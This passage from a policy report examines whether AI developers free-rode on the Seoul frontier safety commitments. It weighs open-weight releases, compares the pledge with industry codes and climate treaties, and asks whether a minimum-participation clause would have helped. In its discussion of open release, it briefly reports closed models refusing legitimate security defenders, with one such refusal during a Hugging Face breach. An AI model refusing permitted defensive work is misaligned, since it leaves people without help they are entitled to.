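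Signatories that had always kept their best models closed didn't give up much either. As Commey points out, selling access to a hosted model protects subscription revenue and brings in data about users, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have kept their flagship weights private even without the pledge.

Since April 2026, Meta has been the company most likely to have given something up. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Two models from signatories, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, reached roughly 17 to 20 times the adoption target that Lambert and Brand set for models of their size. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Wonder, it could probably have taken many users from Qwen and DeepSeek. But Meta had mixed reasons for withholding them, and it did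 not mention the Seoul commitments when it announced Muse Spark Open in October.

The sacrifices that developers more plausibly made for safety were small. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but Moonshot, without citing safety, waited only a few days less between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights.

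### Signing without delivering

An outsider that publishes a dangerous model may be free-riding, but it breaks no promise. A signatory that never writes its framework has broken its promise even if it gains nothing, and this is non-delivery rather than free-riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, likewise distinguishes free-riding from moral hazard, in which members of a scheme neglect the work because nobody can check it. He also discusses adverse selection, in which poor performers join to improve their image.

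The two can overlap when the shared good is the industry's reputation. Nash notes that companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits of trade associations' environmental codes without joining. If the Seoul pledge made governments trust AI companies more, DeepSeek could benefit from that trust without having signed. Mistral, which did sign, could benefit from the same trust and also point to its signature.

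The chemical industry offers the best evidence of how this can go wrong. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main American trade association for chemical makers created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like the Seoul text, the codes described the kind of process companies should have but let them set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

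King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

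Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than similar firms. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than to conclude that it made them worse.

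The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. But members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, or may already have made the easiest improvements.

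King and Lenox warn of a "smoke screen", in which the public finds it harder to tell good performers from bad once both belong to the same programme. This works only while outsiders can't check what members do. They can easily check whether a Seoul signatory has a framework, and companies without one have received poor grades and bad press. A smoke screen is more likely to help a company with a vague framework, because few outsiders can tell whether the company follows it. King and Lenox had a public register of emissions, but no equivalent exists for dangerous capabilities in AI models.

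Evidence from an earlier AI pledge is less conclusive because it has no comparison group. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as red-teaming, watermarking and the security of model weights. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

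The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, while Meta got 67% and NVIDIA 50%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July group was already doing. If so, the scores are a poor measure of what the pledge changed.

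Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company failed to deliver, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private.

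Ten of the companies also signed the Seoul commitments. The eight that have published a safety framework average 67.5% on the White House commitments, and the other two, IBM and Inflection AI, average 45%. The second group has only two companies, and the measures overlap a little because Wang and colleagues used safety frameworks as evidence for their scores. Still, the pattern suggests that whether a company keeps a pledge depends more on the company than on the pledge.

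Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories have no full framework, so they clearly have not delivered on the pledge. It is much less clear that signing improved their reputations. Showing that would require evidence that customers, investors or officials treated a signatory better because it had signed. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, which is some evidence against a reputational benefit in its case.

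### How much did the pledge cost anyone?

Free-riding means benefiting from a burden that others bear. If keeping the Seoul pledge required only a document and some tests from each company, outsiders had little to take advantage of. This explanation fits most of the record. Companies chose their own thresholds, the frameworks of the main open-weight developers did not visibly stop any release, and no signatory has said publicly that it withheld weights because a model had crossed its threshold.

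The pledge to hold back dangerous models required little of companies at first, because it would only affect them once they had such models. Until 2026, the open models that companies wanted to publish were mostly too weak for the pledge to matter. That changed when Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 because it thought the model was dangerous.

Anthropic had already given up other customers by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders when Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which gave everyone a similar ability to build browser attacks. Zhipu was earning substantial revenue from cybersecurity at the time.

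This is the best candidate for free-riding in the record, and one would not have predicted it from the list of signatories. Both companies had signed, and GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, the best non-signatory model for hacking at the time. In the five-developer example, the weakest link would have been a signatory. Two months later Moonshot, which had not signed, removed hacking material from the training data of its next model.

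The pledge didn't prevent Zhipu's release from undoing Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview, but there are two reasons not to blame the pledge for this. Anthropic had a safety policy before Seoul, so it may well have restricted the model anyway. And Zhipu had published no threshold that its release could have broken.

### When a rival's release becomes permission

In the five-developer example, a release by one company makes it rational for the other four to release too. A marginal-risk test can make that reaction part of a developer's framework. Once a rival has published, the harm that the developer's own model would add falls from 5 units to zero, so the developer can release it and still comply fully with the framework. A competitor clause has a similar effect.

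OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the clearest case of a signatory using outsiders' models in this way. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. All three open models they named as baselines came from outsiders (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba). OpenAI relied on that comparison to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

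If those three companies had published nothing, OpenAI would have found it much harder to reach that conclusion. It might still have released the model, since gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold in its framework, so the outsiders' releases helped justify the decision but did not clearly change it. To show that a rival's release changed a decision, we would need a case where a company published a model above its own limit because the rival had gone first, and no such case has come to light.

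A release by a signatory, such as Zhipu, can also help a non-signatory, such as Moonshot, justify its own. Moonshot has said it does not want to extend the limit of AI's hacking ability. If it meant the limit among downloadable models, then after Zhipu released GLM-5.3, Moonshot could release a model with stronger hacking ability than before and still be consistent with that statement. Each release can justify the next one in this way, whether or not the developers signed.

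The same reasoning applies to countries. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, warned that delaying American releases would let foreign models get ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that competitive and geopolitical pressure discourages any single developer from holding back. It adds that a developer would need more confidence in its risk tests than current methods can give. A company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous, but certain that a rival will publish, has little reason to hold back.

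### If open release does more good than harm

All of this assumes that holding back dangerous weights benefits others, which supporters of open models can reject. If the best downloadable model does the world more good than harm, the company that publishes it supplies a public good. This would be a best-shot good, since everybody can use the best model as soon as one company releases it. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the basis of more than 300,000 others by its own count, would then be a contributor, and the free-riders would be companies that build on Qwen and publish nothing themselves.

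This is a serious objection, though it may be right only for some models. Casper and colleagues see clear benefits in open weights and think it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models. They also warn that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

Commey looks at the disagreement in terms of who can get a similar model elsewhere, since withholding a model delays only those who can't. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer options. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). These are the people for whom publishing the weights at the start would have made a difference.

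With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, publishing would make a difference to 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders after one year, which favours release. But nearly all casual attackers would gain from publication, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Whether release is better overall depends on how much damage casual attackers do, how well defenders use the model, and how much harm comes from being unable to recall the weights.

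Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 33% and keeping the model closed in 32%. The result mostly shows that neither side can settle the argument without better data.

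Under the same model, Zhipu's two weeks appear to have been of little use. Commey assumes that a selected defender needs about five months on average to turn access into working protection. The defender then has about a 9% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or the weights become public if the head start is two weeks, and a 42% chance if it is 90 days. Real defenders may be faster, especially with a model that writes its own patches, but they would have to be far faster for two weeks to be enough.

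To decide whether outsiders are doing harm or good, researchers would need to measure how quickly attackers and defenders each obtain a comparable model, and how long defenders then take to install protection. They would also need to know how many attacks and how much useful security work were possible only because the weights were public, and how often closed models refuse legitimate defenders. The Hugging Face breach included one such refusal, but a single incident cannot show how common they are.

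Companies could use their own records to answer much of the question of whether anyone free-rode on the pledge. Each could disclose which models it had wanted to publish, which rule stopped it and what it expected to lose. If Meta's records showed that Muse Wonder had failed a safety test for open release and that its users had gone to Alibaba's Qwen instead, the case for free-riding would be much stronger. If they showed that Meta had withheld the weights to protect its sales, Alibaba would have gained from an ordinary business decision rather than from the pledge.

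## Would a minimum-participation condition have changed the result?

A minimum-participation condition probably would not have improved the result. Under such a condition, an agreement binds nobody until enough parties, or the right ones, have joined. The Seoul list of May 2024 would have met a condition based on the number of companies, and probably one based on downloads, so neither would have changed much. It would have failed a condition that required every developer with a leading open model to join. This condition fits the problem best, since one release can undo everyone else's restraint, but it could also have kept the pledge from taking effect.

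### How the condition works

Suppose ten companies are considering a promise to hold back dangerous models, and the promise takes effect once eight have signed. The first company to sign isn't bound until seven others sign, so it doesn't risk restraining itself while its rivals carry on. Once seven have signed, the eighth company decides whether the promise takes effect. If it refuses, the seven stay free to release dangerous models.

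In the version of the earlier five-developer example where harm builds up gradually, each release gives its developer 2 units and takes 1 unit from each of the five. All five therefore release, and each ends up at −3. With a minimum-participation condition, they could sign a pledge that takes effect only when a set number have joined.

| Signers required | Each signer's payoff if the pledge starts | Each outsider's payoff | Everyone's payoff if it never starts |
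|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Three | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Four | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Five | 0 | No outsiders | −3 |

With a threshold of four, each of the four signers gets −1, which is better than the −3 everyone would get if one of them refused and stopped the pledge. The fifth developer gets +1 by staying out and would drop to 0 if it joined, so the pledge never gets more signers than the threshold requires. Only a threshold of five prevents free-riding, but it lets any one company block the pledge.

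The clause also works only if the signers gain from everyone's restraint. Suppose a single release does all the damage, but most of it falls on the public and each developer bears only 1 unit. If all five release, each gains 2 and loses 1, ending at +1 rather than the 0 it would get if everyone held back. No developer would then want the agreement, even with full participation. They might want it if they mostly took customers from one another, because their gains would largely cancel out when they all released.

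### Agreements that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett developed much of the theory for environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if each member prefers to stay in, given how the others would respond if it left. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied a model in which the terms, the number of members and the behaviour of non-members are determined together, and another in which countries face the same choice repeatedly and can renegotiate. He found in both that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

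A large part of the difficulty is punishing free-riders. Deterring countries that are strongly tempted to free-ride takes a severe penalty, but penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so the threat isn't believable. Barrett adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

He also warns against treating full participation as proof that nobody is free-riding. Every country might join a treaty whose requirements are too weak, because stricter ones would drive some away. The Seoul pledge looks similar, since companies with very different policies could all sign a text that let each choose its own threshold. A participation condition might have weakened the text further, because the drafters would have had to satisfy even the most reluctant company they needed.

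Someone also has to choose the threshold in the clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) asked why countries that would like to free-ride accept a rule that makes it harder. In their model, later published as *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, countries first choose the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. Some of the countries end up in an agreement, which the threshold sustains. All of them may accept the rule, even if some don't intend to sign. In the five-developer example, a company that hoped to be the one outsider would vote for a threshold of four.

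The practical effect of such clauses is less certain. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) used economic experiments to test voting on thresholds. It noted that almost all environmental treaties set a minimum for participation, but that researchers knew little about whether this helps countries cooperate.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it could take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries or regional blocs had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Enough of them ratified it, and the treaty took effect on that date.

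The threshold was only one reason Montreal succeeded. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for compliance. India initially stayed out because it planned to expand its production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering money. The two-thirds rule probably made the trade restrictions more effective, since losing access to most of the world market costs a country far more than losing access to eleven small markets.

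The same threat helped with compliance. When Russia suggested that it might not meet its obligations, the other members indicated that they could restrict its trade. Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter members from breaking its rules, because leaving is more tempting than breaking them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a similar clause that was much harder to satisfy. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). Enough countries ratified early on, but their share of emissions was too small. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the treaty could not take effect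 without Russia, which had 17% of the emissions (UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005)).

Russia ratified in November 2004 as the 128th party and raised the share to 61.6%, according to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. Without Russia the share was below 45%, so Russia alone had been able to decide whether the treaty took effect for the other 127 parties. Kyoto took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after countries agreed the text. Climate Action Network's *Why the Kyoto Protocol is a Historic Milestone* notes that the treaty's overall target was a cut of only 5.2% from 1990 levels. The clause worked as written, but the treaty still started without the United States, the largest emitter, because the 55% threshold was low enough to reach without it.

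### Three conditions for the Seoul list

Nobody proposed a minimum-participation clause for the Seoul commitments, so the first two thresholds below are borrowed from the Montreal Protocol. The third, invented for this report, requires participation from every developer whose open-weight model is close to the best one available.

| Condition | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least eleven companies | Met, with 16 | Met, with 20 |
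| Signatories have two-thirds of open-weight downloads | Probably met | Not met, with less than half |
| Every developer with an open model close to the best | Not met, without Alibaba and DeepSeek | Not met, without Moonshot |

The companies would have met the first condition on the day they signed, so it would have given outsiders no extra reason to join. The signatories also didn't need it to spare them from going first and hoping the rest would follow, because sixteen companies announced the pledge together.

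The best evidence on downloads in May 2024 comes from a later count. Lambert and Brand counted 339 million cumulative downloads by March 2025, of which 242 million, or 71%, were of American and European models. Most of those models came from companies that had signed, such as Meta, Google and Mistral. The Chinese share was growing quickly by then, so the signatories' share was probably higher in May 2024.

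By September 2026 Alibaba's Qwen alone had 51% of monthly language-model downloads on Hugging Face, up from 7% in July 2024, while Meta's share had fallen from 30% to 4.6%. These figures come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) and deserve some caution because the analysis is machine-written. But Hugging Face's own figures also show Qwen ahead, with about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

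Data on actual use show the same pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 scientific papers using a single model family used an open-weight one. Qwen and DeepSeek made up 25 of those 44 percentage points. Neither family's developer signed the commitments, so signatories accounted for at most 43% of the open-weight use (19 of the 44 points).

The result would depend heavily on whether the condition applied once or continuously. Montreal and Kyoto applied theirs once, to bring each treaty into force. A Seoul pledge with the same kind of clause would probably have taken effect in May 2024 and stayed in force as Qwen overtook all other developers in downloads, just as the real pledge did. If the clause had required signatories to keep two-thirds of downloads, the pledge would have lapsed by 2026, when some open models had become dangerous enough for it to matter.

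Under the third condition, the pledge would have needed both Alibaba and DeepSeek in May 2024 if "close" had meant within a few points of the leading open model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 was the leading open model, but Alibaba had released Qwen1.5-110B in April and DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V2 in early May. By their developers' own figures, both scored within about one point of Llama 3's largest version on MMLU.

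In late 2026 the condition clearly fails. Hugging Face published its autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that by then GLM-5.3, from the signatory Zhipu, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot, which had not signed, had each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test.

A minimum-participation condition would have given Alibaba and DeepSeek a reason to sign if they wanted Meta, Mistral and Zhipu to hold back and believed that the pledge would make those companies do so. Signing would also have required little of them. But the signatories were going to publish most of their models anyway, and Alibaba was about to win much of the market, so it had little to gain from an agreement on restraint. If Alibaba had refused, the commitments would not have applied to the sixteen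 companies that did sign.

### The moving list of leaders

Montreal and Kyoto could use fixed base years because countries' shares of consumption and emissions change slowly, but a list of leading open-weight developers goes out of date within months. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and by January had 27% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. Meta had dropped out of their ranking by August 2025.

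Some of today's leading open-weight developers would not have been on a list drawn up in 2024. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that Moonshot and Baidu kept their models mostly closed until they turned to open release between February and July 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded in 2025, released the 952-billion-parameter model Inkling in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) lists Inkling among the few very large open models that American companies had built themselves. If a pledge had required all leading developers to take part, each newcomer to that group would have had to join for the pledge to stay in force.

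That gives newcomers considerable power. A company that has just caught up could demand weaker rules in return for its signature, or refuse to sign and free all its rivals from their promises. A lower threshold, such as four of the five leading developers, would stop any one company from vetoing the agreement. But it would also let one developer stay out, and that developer alone could publish the model that criminals want.

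### Who does the measuring?

Downloads are easy to count but are a poor measure of danger. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, 华尔街见闻 reports, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, while those with more than 100 billion, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, account for 1%. A company could therefore account for most downloads with tiny models that are useless for attacks, while the most dangerous model accounted for very few.

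The count also depends on who gets credit for a copy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads of all kinds of models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community that repackages other developers' work had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. The count that gave Qwen 51% credited every copy to the developer of the original model. Signatories could have argued for months over which method determined whether they had any obligations.

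A capability condition would measure something more relevant, but it needs an agreed test, a margin and a body to judge the results. An honest tester could easily put a company in the wrong group by using unsuitable settings, as Japan's first run of GLM-5.3 showed. The British and American institutes have the skill to do the testing, but it is hard to imagine Alibaba letting an American government agency decide when its obligations begin, or Meta accepting a Chinese one.

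### Competition law and companies that don't deliver

Companies that agree with each other to limit a product may break competition law, though countries can make such agreements. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar rule. In Seoul, each company made its promise to two governments and set its own limits. A promise to withhold models only if rivals with two-thirds of the market do the same would look more like an agreement between competitors to restrict supply.

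Such an agreement can still be legal if its benefits are large enough. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement by the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making the least energy-efficient models. AI companies could ask for similar approval, but they would need it in several jurisdictions and would have to show that the public gained more from safety than it lost in access to models.

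Copying Montreal's trade restrictions would be harder still. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run large cloud businesses, could refuse to host open models from developers without a safety framework. That would hurt an outsider that wanted corporate customers. But the cloud companies would lose business, the refusal would look like a boycott, and anyone could still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

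A participation condition, however well designed, would have counted signatures. Mistral and Zhipu would have helped to satisfy it in May 2024, yet neither had published a framework two years later. The organisers could have counted published frameworks instead, and the companies would have met a threshold of eleven by March 2025. But companies would then have had to publish their frameworks before they had any obligation to do so.

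### The case for going first

The opposite approach is for a few companies to commit without waiting for others. They show that the work is feasible, give others a document to copy and make it more awkward to refuse. A conditional pledge has none of these effects until the last required company joins. If the Seoul pledge had depended on Alibaba and DeepSeek joining, companies might have published fewer than the nine frameworks that followed the summit.

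The four companies that joined in February 2025 give this argument modest support. NVIDIA published a framework at about the time it signed. Magic had published one in July 2024, seven months before signing, so signing cannot have caused it to publish, though it may have been following a new norm. MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing by early 2026. Two of the four had therefore published frameworks, compared with ten of the original sixteen. The British government's list has not grown since those four joined, even though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have become far more prominent.

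Legislation is better evidence. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. In the law's opening findings, the legislature says that major developers had already established the practice of publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but that voluntary reporting had not been consistent enough.

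This is how a norm is supposed to become law, but Seoul was not the only cause. California legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Three companies also had frameworks before Seoul.

The EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk also cannot have come from the pledge, because EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed in Seoul. The Code of Practice came later, and its drafters could draw on a dozen published frameworks when deciding what companies should write. The pledge probably made the details of both laws easier to settle, but the idea of regulating frontier models was already well advanced.

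Unlike voluntary commitments, laws apply to companies that haven't agreed to them. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and still has to obey the Act. But a law covers only the companies that fall within its definitions and jurisdiction. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of California's threshold, so SB 53 did not require it to publish a framework before it released GLM-5.3.
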